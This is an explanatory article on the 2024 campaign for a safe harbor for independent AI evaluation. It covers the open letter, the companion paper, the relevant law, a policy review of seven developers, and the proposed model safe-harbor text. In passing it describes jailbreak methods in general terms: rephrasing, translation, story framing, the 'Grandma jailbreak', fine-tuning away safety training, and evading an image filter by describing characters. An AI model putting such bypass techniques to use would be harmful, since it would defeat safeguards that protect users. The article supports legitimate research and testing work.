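# The 2024 campaign for a safe harbor for independent AI evaluation

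## Outside testing of AI systems before 2024 and its legal position

On 5 March 2024, a group of AI researchers published an open letter, "A Safe Harbor for Independent AI Evaluation" (the 2024 letter), asking AI companies not to sue or ban outsiders who test their released systems in good faith. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) explained the reasons at length in a paper published the same day, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, and drafted the promises they wanted companies to make. A legal safe harbor shields people from liability as long as they meet its conditions. Many software companies already offered one to security researchers, and the campaign wanted AI companies to do the same for people who test their systems.

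Independent evaluation is the testing of a released AI system by people its developer neither employs nor selects. The developer is the company that builds the model and controls access to it. Developers also test their own models before release, and some invite experts to help. Those experts work with the company's permission, while independent evaluators are subject to the same rules as ordinary customers.

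### How an outsider tests a deployed model

An outside tester of a chatbot or image generator usually starts by opening an account and accepting the terms of service, the contract between company and user. The tester then types requests into the chat window or sends them in bulk through an API, an interface that lets a program query the model. The company also has a usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with the model. A user who breaks this policy also breaks the terms of service, and the company may close the account or sue.

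This puts testers in an awkward position, because the only way to test a safeguard is to try to get past it. To find out whether a chatbot will write hate speech or explain how to acquire a weapon, a tester has to ask it to, and a plain request is rarely enough. Testers rephrase the request, translate it, or put it in a story. A prompt that gets past the safeguard is called a "jailbreak". Trying to make a system misbehave in order to find its flaws is called red teaming, a term AI researchers borrowed from computer security. In that field, a red team is a group that an organization authorizes to imitate an attacker, but in AI the term also covers people whom nobody has authorized.

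Longpre and colleagues listed what outside testers had found by early 2024, including weaknesses involving languages with little training data, attacks that relied on persuasion, and ways for customers to remove a model's safety training through the developer's own customization service. They also concluded that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney prohibited much of this research.

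Researchers could avoid the account problem by testing Meta's Llama 2. Meta let people download the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, and run it on a private machine where no company could cut off their access. But ChatGPT, which had passed 100 million weekly users, could not be downloaded this way, and researchers generally preferred to test systems that many people were already using.

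### Security flaws, safety flaws and the protection of hackers

A security flaw, such as a bug that shows one customer another customer's conversations, lets someone get at data or systems without permission. A safety flaw is harmful or unwanted behavior by the model itself, and it can occur even when every password and access control works as designed. In the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order*, Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra called the search for safety flaws "guardrail hacking". Their examples were prompts that draw out discrimination, harmful advice, wrong calculations or abusive language.

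The distinction matters because the protections that existed before 2024 were developed for security flaws. They did not come easily, and as recently as October 2021 Missouri threatened to sue a reporter who had pointed out a flaw in a state website, one of several such threats that Longpre and colleagues cite. But over time many organizations came to see uninvited testers as useful and wrote policies for dealing with them.

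The basic document is a vulnerability disclosure policy, in which a company tells outsiders which systems they may probe, how to report what they find and when they may publish, usually 90 days after the report. Typical rules also forbid disrupting the service and require a tester who comes across other people's data to stop, report it and delete any copies. Some companies add a bug bounty, a cash reward for valid reports.

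Many also add a legal safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows the policy. HackerOne, which hosts disclosure and bounty programs for other organizations, advises its clients to state that they consider such research authorized. US anti-hacking law depends on whether access was authorized, so a company that has given permission in advance will struggle to claim later that the access was unauthorized. According to HackerOne, General Motors, John Deere, the US Postal Service and the UK Ministry of Defence all offer safe harbors. By early 2024 several AI developers also offered them, but mostly for traditional security problems such as unauthorized access to accounts.

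On 19 May 2022, the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors for the first time not to charge good-faith security research under the main anti-hacking statute. The department defined such research as accessing a computer solely for "good-faith testing, investigation, and/or correction of a security flaw or vulnerability". The tester must work in a way designed to avoid harm and use the results mainly to make the systems concerned, or their users, safer. Someone who finds a flaw in order to extort the owner does not qualify, even if they call it research. The department added that breaking an access restriction in a website's terms of service is not enough by itself to justify federal charges.

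This policy had two gaps for AI testers. First, it binds only prosecutors. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* notes that it has no effect on civil claims, so a company could still sue. Second, its definition mentions safety only as a purpose of the research. The researcher must still be looking for "a security flaw or vulnerability", and it is doubtful that a chatbot's racist answer counts as either. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, raised this uncertainty with the department, and in an April 2024 letter urged it to give AI trustworthiness research protections similar to those for security research (Cohen, 2024). Two years later, in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, Cohen still said that the department's language "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

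Part of the difference is age. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) notes that red teaming has a long history and formal disclosure procedures in cybersecurity, but is new to AI.

### What a company could sue over

The simplest legal claim against a tester is breach of contract, because the tester accepted terms of service that forbid certain requests and then made those requests. A court might refuse to enforce terms that conflict with public policy, but few researchers can afford a lawsuit to find out.

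The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), passed in 1986, penalizes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization" or who "exceeds authorized access" and so obtains information. It allows civil suits as well as prosecution. Whether breaking a website's terms makes access unauthorized has long been in dispute. The Supreme Court narrowed the statute in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which treated access as a gate that is either up or down. Under that reading, a person who may enter does not violate the act merely by entering for a forbidden purpose. The court expressly declined to decide whether a contract, as opposed to a technical barrier, can count as a gate, as Alex Abdo and four co-authors noted in *A Safe Harbor for Platform Research* (2022), written for the Knight Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University. It is also unclear whether a user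 violates the act by returning after a company revokes permission. Longpre and colleagues thought a developer could bring a CFAA claim against someone who used its model in an unintended way, but conceded that the law on adversarial attacks against AI is complicated.

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which Congress wrote in 1998, bans bypassing technical locks that control access to copyrighted works. It too allows civil suits. An AI model runs on software that its developer can claim as a copyrighted work, so the developer might argue that a filter or an account check is a lock and that a jailbreak bypasses it. The section had hindered conventional security researchers enough that they sought and won an exemption. A petitioner asked for a similar exemption for research on AI bias in 2023. Testers in early 2024 had no assurance that the section allowed their work, but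 the US Copyright Office has since clarified that common AI research techniques do not violate it, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*.

### The precedent of social media research

The campaign took much of its design from an earlier dispute between social media companies and the people who study them. Much of that research depends on collecting posts automatically, or on setting up accounts that imitate different kinds of users to see what the platform shows each of them. The platforms ban both methods. On 6 August 2018 the Knight Institute asked Facebook to amend its terms so that journalists and researchers could use such methods in the public interest. The Knight Institute's *Facebook Should Lift Restrictions on Public-Interest Journalism and Research* (2020) reports that more than 200 researchers backed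 the request in an open letter in June 2019, and that Facebook discussed the proposal but turned it down, saying that it could not tell good-faith from bad-faith uses of the same tools.

The dispute became much sharper over a project at New York University. Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, who ran the university's Ad Observatory, offered Facebook users a browser plug-in called Ad Observer. Volunteers who installed it sent the researchers copies of the ads they saw on Facebook, with some anonymous information about how advertisers had targeted those ads. The NYU team used the data to check Facebook's public ad library, which the company described as a comprehensive record of political advertising, and showed that it missed tens of thousands of political ads.

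Facebook sent Edelson and McCoy a cease-and-desist letter on 16 October 2020, and they kept the plug-in running. On 3 August 2021 the company shut down their accounts, hours after Edelson had told it that they were studying disinformation about the attack on the US Capitol. They also lost access to the research tools that Facebook provided to approved users, which hampered their other work. The Knight Institute represented both researchers, so its account gives their side of the dispute, but the dates and the suspension are not in doubt. The NetGain Partnership, a group of foundations, publicly asked Facebook to restore the accounts and adopt a safe harbor.

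With the voluntary route closed, the Knight Institute turned to legislation. In January 2022 it published a draft bill under which nobody could be sued or prosecuted for collecting certain information from a platform, provided the project met several conditions:

- The information had to be public, or concern advertisements, or fall into a category that the Federal Trade Commission had approved.
- The purpose had to be to inform the public about matters of public concern, and the researcher could not use the information for anything else.
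- The researcher had to take reasonable measures to protect users' privacy, could not pass the data to a government body, and could not materially burden the platform's operation.

The bill protected projects that met its conditions, whatever the researcher's credentials. Its drafters reasoned that people without formal posts do much of the useful work, and that it would be dangerous to let either a platform or the government decide who counts as a researcher. If a platform sued, the researcher would have to show a court that the project had met the conditions. The drafters argued that this also answered Facebook's objection, because the company would not have to sort honest users from dishonest ones in advance. A court could judge the conduct afterwards, they said, and a commercial data harvester would fail the test. Senators Chris Coons, Rob Portman and Amy Klobuchar put the text almost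 unchanged into their draft Platform Accountability and Transparency Act.

The bill protected researchers from legal action but left platforms free to put up technical barriers. Researchers who collect public posts can often work around these barriers, but those testing a chatbot cannot work around the loss of an account. The 2024 campaign therefore asked for protection of accounts as well.

In November 2023, Ars Technica reported that more than 100 researchers said they had stopped studying X, formerly Twitter, for fear that its owner, Elon Musk, might sue. Longpre and colleagues cited that report as one reason to set rules before AI companies adopted the same practices.

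They also argued that AI companies were in a stronger position than the platforms had ever been. Anyone can use a search engine without an account, and many social media posts are public, but the leading AI models required an account and showed their answers only to the person who asked. To get evidence of harmful replies, a tester therefore generally had to produce them by making requests that the usage policy forbade, under an account the developer could close. Developers also disclosed little about how people used their systems and often withheld the size, design and training data of their models, which left outsiders little else to examine.

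### Promises and proposals in 2023

By then the largest developers had said they wanted outside help. On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, which ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023) lists as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The fourth commitment in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) was to encourage third parties to find and report weaknesses. The companies agreed to reward people who responsibly reported weaknesses, including "unsafe behaviors", either through new bounties, contests or prizes or by extending the bug bounties they already ran to cover AI.

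The promise went beyond security by mentioning unsafe behaviors, but it was otherwise weak. It applied only to future models more powerful than any then on the market, which excluded GPT-4 and Claude 2, the systems people were using. A company could arguably satisfy it by adding its chatbot to a bounty program that paid only for security bugs. None of the seven companies promised not to sue testers or close their accounts. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), written by six of the campaign's authors, called the follow-through uneven. Some companies paid for security flaws, it said, but few strongly encouraged safety research or gave good-faith researchers concrete protection.

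President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, left the same gap. It defined AI red teaming broadly enough to include searching for discriminatory or otherwise harmful outputs. But Geiger and Chopra of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law found that it did not discuss independent researchers, and they doubted that the legal protections for security research covered guardrail hacking. They wanted federal agencies to clarify what those protections covered and to extend them where they were inadequate.

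The center also hosts the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group. Its founding members included Google, Intel and the bug bounty companies HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Intigriti, according to TechTarget's *Hacking Policy Council launches, aims to improve bug disclosure*. In December 2023 the council called on governments to "clarify and extend legal protections for independent AI red teaming". It added that the customs of security disclosure, under which the finder gives a company time to fix a flaw and the company does not retaliate, "should eventually apply" to reports of misaligned AI behavior. Longpre and colleagues quoted the council's call for legal protections three months later, but they asked developers, rather than governments, to act first.

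## The open letter of March 2024, its signatories and its evidence

The organizers posted the letter on a website of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and invited anyone who agreed with it to sign. They sent it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Midjourney and other companies. Longpre and colleagues summarized the argument of the 2024 paper in a blog post, which the Knight Institute published on its site. Nitasha Tiku covered the letter in *The Washington Post*, and several technology outlets also covered it.

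The paper has 23 authors, and all but one listed an affiliation, covering eleven universities and two nonprofit groups. Percy Liang of Stanford and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton are computer science professors, Ashwin Ramaswami was a law student at Georgetown, and Aviya Skowron worked at EleutherAI, a nonprofit that trains open language models. The author without an affiliation was Reid Southen, an artist whose account Midjourney had repeatedly suspended. None listed an affiliation with a company whose policies they reviewed.

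### The letter's claims and its two requests

The other nonprofit, the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance (ARVA), endorsed the letter and summarized it. As Blili-Hamelin, Anderson and colleagues, in *ARVA Announces Support for Open Letter on Voluntary Safe Harbor Protections*, set them out, its main points were, in order:

- Independent evaluation is necessary if the public is to know about widely used generative AI systems and hold their makers accountable.
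- The current policies of AI companies "can chill independent evaluation".
- Companies should give good-faith research on safety and trustworthiness basic protections and more equitable access.

Longpre and colleagues defended the first point at length in the paper. Outsiders could rarely reproduce the results that developers published from their own tests, and a company that picks its own auditor creates a well-known conflict of interest. An in-house team may also be too small or too uniform to anticipate what happens when people all over the world use a product. The paper quoted a statement that the Ada Lovelace Institute and about a dozen other civil society groups had issued after the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023: "Companies cannot be allowed to assign and mark their own homework."

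The letter's second point is more cautious than some of the coverage suggested. It states that policies "can" chill evaluation, without saying how often they do.

The third point led to the two requests, which the signers called "simple policy changes". DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024) reproduced their wording. The first was for a legal safe harbor that would "indemnify good faith independent AI safety, security, and trustworthiness research", if the researcher followed established rules for disclosing vulnerabilities. The second was for "more equitable access, by using independent reviewers to moderate researchers' evaluation applications". The drafters expected these reviewers to protect researchers who followed the rules from "counterproductive account suspensions", and to ease the worry that companies were choosing their own evaluators.

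"Indemnify" was an odd choice of word because it usually means to cover someone's losses, and the promises that Longpre and colleagues drafted committed a company only to refrain from suing and to take some related steps. They had also used "indemnifying" in the paper's abstract, but had replaced it with "protecting" by July 2024, when the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) published the paper as *Position: A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*.

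The second request also differs from the paper's, which was for a technical safe harbor, a direct promise not to penalize accounts for good-faith research. The paper presented independent review of applications as one way to keep that promise, and appeals after a suspension as another. A company could therefore do what the letter literally asked, by having outsiders review applications, and still ban a researcher who had never applied.

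### Who signed

DailyAI reported more than 100 signers on 7 March, two days after publication. Mearian, in a syndicated news report, counted more than 150. ETCentric's *Researchers Call for Safe Harbor for the Evaluation of AI Tools* then reported more than 300, and described them as researchers, academics, creatives, journalists and legal professionals. By mid-2024 the Federation of American Scientists was reporting over 350. The list seems to have stopped growing around then, since Longpre gave roughly the same number in October.

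The total is respectable for a young research field, and the range of professions reflects how many kinds of people test AI systems. Artists check whether image generators copy their work, and journalists look for harmful answers. But people signed because they agreed with the proposal, whether or not they had lost an account or abandoned a project, so the number of signatures does not measure how much research the companies' rules had prevented. The campaign relied on the paper for evidence of that.

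### The review of seven developers

Longpre and colleagues examined the public policies of seven developers, taking one main system from each. They asked three kinds of question:

- **Access.** Could researchers query the system through a public API? Could they see more than its final answers, and did the company run a researcher access program?
- **Protection.** Did the company have a bug bounty and a legal safe harbor?
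- **Enforcement.** Did the company explain how it detected violations of its usage policy, give users a reason when it acted against them, and let them appeal?

Each company received full, partial or no credit on each question. An appendix explained most of the criteria and linked to the evidence for each mark. The results were as follows.

| Developer and system | Deeper access | Researcher access | Bug bounty | Legal safe harbor | Explains enforcement | Gives reasons | Allows appeals |
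|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partial | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google, Gemini | No | No | Yes | No | No | Partial | No |
| Anthropic, Claude 2 | No | Partial | No | Partial | Yes | No | No |
| Inflection, Pi | No | No | No | No | No | Partial | Yes |
| Meta, Llama 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partial | No | No | No |
| Midjourney, v6 | No | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
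| Cohere, Command | No | Unclear | No | No, but allowed adversarial tests | No | No | No |

All seven companies had a usage policy. None earned full credit for a safe harbor, which required covering safety flaws as well as security flaws. Anthropic and Meta protected only security research. OpenAI came closest because it had widened its safe harbor in late January, after seeing a draft of the paper. Cohere permitted "intentional stress testing" under certain conditions but made no promise about lawsuits.

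The enforcement results were just as patchy. No company told users specifically why a particular prompt had broken the rules, although Google and Inflection gave some general explanation. Anthropic described how it enforced its policy but published no way for suspended users to appeal. Midjourney offered an appeal but disclosed little about how it caught violations.

These findings were consistent with the 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index, an audit by several of the same researchers. The developers it assessed met, on average, only 25% of the criteria on policy enforcement and evaluation.

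The review is inconsistent in places. Its main text says that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta had bug bounties "and even safe harbors", but its appendix lists no safe harbor for Google and no bounty for Anthropic. The appendix is the better guide because it gives criteria and evidence, though its table credits Cohere with a researcher access program while the accompanying text says that only OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic offered such access. The main finding is unaffected, because no company had a full safe harbor in either version.

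Some of the marks also need interpreting. Meta received credit for researcher access because it had released Llama 2's weights. OpenAI received credit for deeper access because its API showed the scores the model gave to its five most likely next words. Those scores are useful for some experiments but far less than Meta provided.

A more basic limit is that the team reviewed only documents. A published appeals process may not work, and a company may tolerate tests that its rules forbid. The review is therefore good evidence of what companies had promised in early 2024, but weak evidence of how they treated researchers.

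Six of the authors restated the results in a February 2025 policy brief for Stanford HAI and improved the design by splitting the safe harbor question into three: whether a company protected security research, whether it protected research on safety and other flaws, and whether it reserved the right to decide alone who was acting in good faith. They also added a question about independent review of access applications, which matched the letter's second request. They concluded that company practices had been "inconsistent, opaque, and burdensome" and that none of the seven companies offered comprehensive protection.

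### What researchers reported

To find out how the rules worked in practice, Longpre et al. drew on informal discussions among themselves and with colleagues who tested AI systems. They sorted what they heard into six themes but did not state how many people took part or how many reported each problem.

The most important theme was a chilling effect on research. Researchers use the same accounts for many projects, so losing an account over one risky test may also stop unrelated work. "A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" reports that many researchers waited to see what others got away with and then stayed within those limits. This delayed some studies and narrowed others.

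Researchers also had a reason to prefer milder tests, which might annoy a company less, over tests of the most serious dangers. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* suggested that researchers might study text when images would be more disturbing, or avoid testing a model's ability to use software tools. If this happened often, published research would have been thinnest on the risks the public most needed to know about.

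The discussions also covered what happens after a researcher finds a flaw. It was unclear whether to warn the company first, and whether to publish the prompts that worked or only describe them. Some researchers might share too much, while others told only a few close contacts, so their work was hard to reproduce and the public learned of the flaws later. Companies differed so much in their procedures, and in whether they replied at all, that researchers could not follow one set of rules everywhere.

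Longpre (2024) said in an October talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, that an attack that works on one company's model may work on several others, and that the finder may not know which companies to warn. Researchers ended up looking for individual employees' email addresses. Academics who feared that a rival would publish first had an incentive to post their findings on Twitter immediately. A safe harbor would not remove that incentive by itself, but its disclosure rules could specify where to send a report and how long to wait before publishing.

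"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" also raised a complaint of favoritism, describing a "strong impression" that knowing OpenAI employees made it easier to get into the company's programs. Applicants without such contacts sometimes heard nothing or were rejected without explanation. The paper acknowledged that this could have an innocent explanation, since companies had assigned few people to a large backlog of applications.

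The remaining theme was the difficulty of choosing which models to test. Researchers preferred to study widely used products, but they could see little of how these worked. When a commercial chatbot refused a request, an outsider could not tell whether the refusal came from the model, a separate filter on the prompt, or the website cutting off the answer. The company might also change the model halfway through a study. Downloadable models solved these problems but had fewer users. Neither of the letter's requests would have resolved this dilemma, since a researcher with a protected account would still see only what the company chose to show.

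### The suspensions and the threat of lawsuits

The paper's most concrete evidence was that companies had already suspended accounts. Longpre and colleagues wrote that they knew of suspensions by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney during public interest research, and that Midjourney had suspended the most accounts. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, and described only Southen's case.

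Their reason for withholding details is understandable, since a researcher who has regained an account may not want to draw attention to it. But without those details, readers cannot check whether the other researchers had stayed within ordinary disclosure rules, or how long they were locked out. The authors also did not say how many accounts the four companies had suspended, or how many researchers had run similar tests without trouble. The evidence establishes that suspensions happened at four of the seven developers, but not how great a risk a typical tester ran.

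It is also unclear why the companies suspended researchers' accounts. OpenAI said in its GPT-4 documentation that it used a mix of human reviewers and automated systems to find misuse. A researcher's request for dangerous instructions looks much like anyone else's to such a system, so a suspension does not necessarily mean that a company wanted to suppress criticism. The effect on the researcher was the same either way, and without an explanation or an appeal, a mistaken suspension was hard to correct.

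The 2025 brief for Stanford HAI, by six authors, makes the stronger claim that AI companies "often block safety research" through restrictive terms or by suspending people who report flaws. The review supports the claim about terms, but neither document gives figures showing that suspensions happen often.

The evidence of legal danger was even weaker. Longpre and colleagues pointed to threats against security researchers and social media researchers, but cited no case of an AI developer suing an outside tester. Their closest example was OpenAI's response to a copyright lawsuit that *The New York Times* filed in December 2023. In trying to have the lawsuit dismissed, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's research into ChatGPT amounted to hacking. This showed that a developer was willing to describe unwelcome testing as hacking in court. But OpenAI was defending itself against a large company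 that had sued first, which is quite different from suing a graduate student who had reported a jailbreak.

### How far the rules deterred research

The paper itself gives grounds for an objection, because it shows that researchers were doing this work and publishing it under their own names despite the terms of service. In one passage, Longpre and colleagues cite twenty works to show how much outside red teaming had found. Seven of those works have a first author who also co-wrote the safe harbor paper. Some of these studies used downloadable models, but others attacked commercial products such as GPT-4. Longpre and colleagues also concede that enforcement was "often lax" at OpenAI, whose models were among the most popular targets.

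Longpre answered the objection in the October talk. He said that many people in the audience were at the forefront of safety research and had connections to leading labs, but that in his experience many "less elite folks are fearful of violating terms of service" and of losing their accounts. Some also worried that a company they had embarrassed would not hire them later. On this view, a long list of published attacks is compatible with widespread deterrence, because it includes only the work of people who went ahead.

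This is plausible. A well-known professor who loses an account can email someone at the company, which a student at a less prominent university probably cannot do. But Longpre gave no figures, and he and his co-authors were mostly at prominent universities, so their account of less connected researchers is largely second-hand. The AI campaign had no equivalent of the count of researchers who had stopped studying X.

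"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" describes its sample as imperfect and skewed, since it consisted of people who had chosen to do safety research. The sample left out people who had decided against such research, could not get access, or were scared off by the legal uncertainty, which could make the problem look smaller than it was. But the sample could also be skewed the other way, because people with a bad experience had more reason to discuss it and to join a campaign about it.

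There is a better case that the rules changed which systems people tested. Longpre and colleagues observed that most of the research concentrated on OpenAI's models and on Meta's downloadable models, which people could test without risking suspension. Fear of suspension was only one possible reason. OpenAI's models were also the most widely used, and according to the review, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had no public API, which made large-scale tests of their systems harder regardless of their terms.

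Later papers provide some support. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) reports that developers had targeted AI researchers over their work and that some researchers had been told to redact parts of it. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (November 2026) states that the team tested only models for which it had "license permission or institutional authorization". All five models had downloadable weights. The rules did not stop the study, but it excluded any product whose developer had not given permission, so the public learns less from it about the chatbots people use.

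A survey that included people who had considered running a test but decided against it would have given a better estimate of the research lost. The most useful figures on suspensions would have been how many research accounts each developer had closed and how many it had later restored, which only the developers could count.

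## The legal safe harbor the authors proposed

Longpre and colleagues wrote the legal safe harbor as a short model text that any developer could adopt. They took the promises software companies already made to security researchers and extended them to research on any behavior of an AI system, including behavior the usage policy forbids. The text opens with a general promise not to "threaten or bring any legal action" against anyone who does good-faith research and complies with the company's vulnerability disclosure policy.

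The promise not to threaten legal action matters even when no lawsuit would follow. Facebook's dispute with the New York University researchers began with a cease-and-desist letter, and few academics can afford the lawsuit they would risk by ignoring one.

### The four specific promises

Four specific promises follow the general one. First, the company will not bring a claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act against anyone for bypassing measures that protect the systems its policy covers. This removes the Section 1201 threat, in which a developer argues that its filter is a protective measure and that a jailbreak unlawfully bypasses it. But the promise binds only the company that makes it, so if the filter is another firm's product, that firm might still have a claim.

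Second, the company declares that it considers the research "authorized" under the CFAA and similar state laws. This goes further than a promise not to sue. The offense is access without authorization, so written authorization would also make a prosecutor's case harder, even though the company's promise doesn't bind prosecutors.

It is debatable how much danger this second promise removes. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) warned that merely testing a system in breach of its terms of service could violate the act. The Supreme Court's *Van Buren* decision weakened that reading a year later. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) calls it "a stretch" to treat a jailbreak as hacking, because the user only asks questions, without bypassing any code restriction or faking a password. It takes the same view of people who retrain a downloadable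 model to remove its safeguards, since the developer has already given them the whole model. If this is right, the promise mainly protects testers from a claim they would probably defeat. That protection is still worth having, because defeating the claim would take a lawyer and possibly years.

This promise is worded too narrowly, because it authorizes "your security research" when the proposal was also meant to protect research on safety flaws. A company that copied the sentence could later argue that it never authorized a test for racist answers, although the model text's description of the research it covers would count against that argument. HackerOne later wrote a separate safe harbor for AI research, which CyberScoop describes as building on its earlier one for security.

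The third promise covers breach of contract. The company waives any restriction in its terms of service or usage policy that would prohibit the research, but only for that research. A tester may ask a chatbot for hate speech to see whether it complies, but may not then use the output to harass someone. The waiver does not clearly prevent the company from closing the tester's account, so the authors drafted a separate technical safe harbor.

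Finally, if someone else sues the researcher, the company will "take steps to make known" that the research was in good faith. This could help if the other side's case depends on portraying the researcher as a hacker. But the lawsuit would go ahead, and the text does not specify which steps the company must take. A letter to the court would be enough, and a sentence on the company's website might be too.

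The specific promises name only two federal statutes, and others may also apply to researchers. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) points out that people who probe a model's guardrails may feed it false information, as in the "Grandma jailbreak", where the user asks a chatbot to play a grandmother who shares forbidden information as a bedtime story. The general promise covers any legal action, so it would stop the developer from suing over such a deception, but it would not bind prosecutors.

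### The researcher's duties

In return, the researcher has to follow the usual rules of a security disclosure policy:

- Test only the systems that the company has listed as in scope.
- Report flaws promptly.
- Keep the details confidential for an agreed period after the report, usually 90 days, and for longer if releasing them would break the law.
- Do not violate anyone's privacy, disrupt systems, destroy data or make the service worse for other users.
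- Do not intentionally access, change or use other people's data. If a flaw exposes any, stop, report it and delete all copies.

The company can add to this list, because the researcher must also obey any other rules in its disclosure policy. Those rules could greatly narrow the promises. A company could adopt all four and then list only its website and login system as in scope, which would leave research on the model itself unprotected. Longpre and colleagues tried to rule this out by stating that the safe harbor should cover research into any flaw, including every kind of output that the usage policy prohibits.

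The privacy rule suits databases better than AI models. The paper lists privacy leaks among the harms AI systems cause, and the obvious way to find out whether a chatbot has memorized people's phone numbers is to try to make it produce some. But the rule forbids researchers from intentionally seeking other people's data. Even under a lenient reading, a researcher would have to stop at the first real number, which would not show how often the model leaks. This research would need an exception that the proposed text does not contain.

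### Judging conduct afterwards

Nobody has to apply for the legal safe harbor or prove that they are a researcher. It protects students and professors alike, as long as they follow the rules. If the company thinks someone has broken the rules, it can sue, and a court will then decide whether the safe harbor applies.

The authors took this design from the Knight Institute's draft bill on social media research. The institute chose it for practical reasons and because a law that defined "journalist" narrowly might conflict with the First Amendment. A private company's promise doesn't raise that constitutional problem, but defining who counts as a researcher is as hard for a company as for Congress.

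A company's promise is also weaker than a statute in some ways. The Knight Institute's bill would have bound every social media platform, while the model text binds only the companies that adopt it, and those companies can change their policies at any time.

Because conduct is judged afterwards, researchers also have to decide for themselves whether a project fits the rules, and a judge may later find that it did not. The model text does not mention the burden of proof, which the Knight Institute's bill put on the researcher. But the Knight First Amendment Institute's March 2024 summary limits the protection to cases in which researchers "can subsequently justify their actions in court". A careful tester would therefore keep dated records of every prompt and report. Approval in advance would give more certainty, but someone would have to grant it, and the authors did not want companies to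 have that role.

Longpre and colleagues said the most important condition of a legal safe harbor was that a company not be the only judge of good faith. In early 2024, Meta and Anthropic both reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher was acting in good faith. A company with that power can read the findings before deciding whether its safe harbor promise applies. The more damaging their findings, the less reason researchers would have to rely on that promise.

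This condition appears in the paper's argument but not in the model text, which does not specify who decides whether a researcher has met the terms. Courts normally settle disputes over whether someone has kept to the terms of a promise, so the omission probably favors the researcher. But a company could adopt every clause as written and then add a sentence giving itself sole discretion.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends much the same design. It rejects blanket immunity and would require testers to show that they had met certain conditions, with any decision coming afterwards. It also suggests that a safe harbor could cite best practices from an AI counterpart of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States. A court could then apply an outside standard as well as the company's own policy. Without waiting for legislation,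 developers could use their own websites to post testing permissions and promises not to retaliate.

### An invented example

Suppose a journalist wants to know whether an image generator copies famous cartoon characters. The company has adopted the model text and listed the generator as in scope. The generator refuses any prompt that names a character, so the journalist describes the characters' clothes and faces instead. Out of 200 prompts, 60 produce a recognizable copy. The journalist sends the company the prompts and images on 1 March and gets no reply. The 90 days end on 30 May, and the article appears on 3 June with several of the images.

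The company dislikes the article and considers legal action. It has given up claims under Section 1201, so it cannot argue that the journalist bypassed a copyright lock by describing characters instead of naming them. It also cannot easily accuse the journalist of hacking, because it declared in advance that such research was authorized. Its terms forbid users to create infringing images, but it has waived that rule for the tests. The waiver would not protect the journalist if they began selling prints of the characters.

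Without these promises, the journalist could face a demand for money. In its December 2023 terms, quoted by Longpre and colleagues, Midjourney warned users who knowingly infringed someone's intellectual property and cost the company money: "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". The waiver might not cancel such a demand, because it covers restrictions on research and does not mention debts. The general promise to bring no legal action would cover it.

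The company might still argue that the journalist wanted to get a good story rather than to make anything safer. The authors borrowed the Justice Department's definition of good-faith research, which requires that the results be used mainly to promote security or safety. But they extended it to include drawing out any unwanted behavior that a usage policy normally forbids, and most such policies would forbid copying protected characters. The journalist would probably win this argument, but a clearer definition would have made it unnecessary.

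The film studio that owns the characters has made no promise. If it sues the journalist for printing the images, the company has to make it known that the research was in good faith. That might make the journalist look better in court, but it would not settle whether printing the images was lawful. The studio might prefer to sue the company and use the article as evidence. The company would then be tempted to attack the journalist's methods, much as OpenAI did when it accused *The New York Times* of hacking ChatGPT, but it would have difficulty making that argument about research it had publicly authorized.

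The promises hold only as long as the researcher complies with the policy, and the model text has no smaller penalty for a smaller breach. If the journalist had published on 31 March, after only 30 days, all four promises would have lapsed under a literal reading, even for tests that followed every other rule. The company could then have sued for breach of its terms.

Losing the safe harbor would not mean that the journalist had broken the law, so the company would still have to prove its case. A judge might find that the early article had cost the company nothing, or that the CFAA did not apply to jailbreaks. But the journalist would have to pay a lawyer to make those arguments, which the safe harbor was supposed to prevent.

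### Crimes, other claimants and other countries

A company that gives up its own right to sue still cannot stop the state from prosecuting. Longpre and colleagues noted that many violations of the CFAA are crimes, as are some violations of Section 1201, particularly those committed willfully and for financial gain. The company's authorization may help a defendant under the CFAA, but it is no defense under laws that do not depend on the company's permission.

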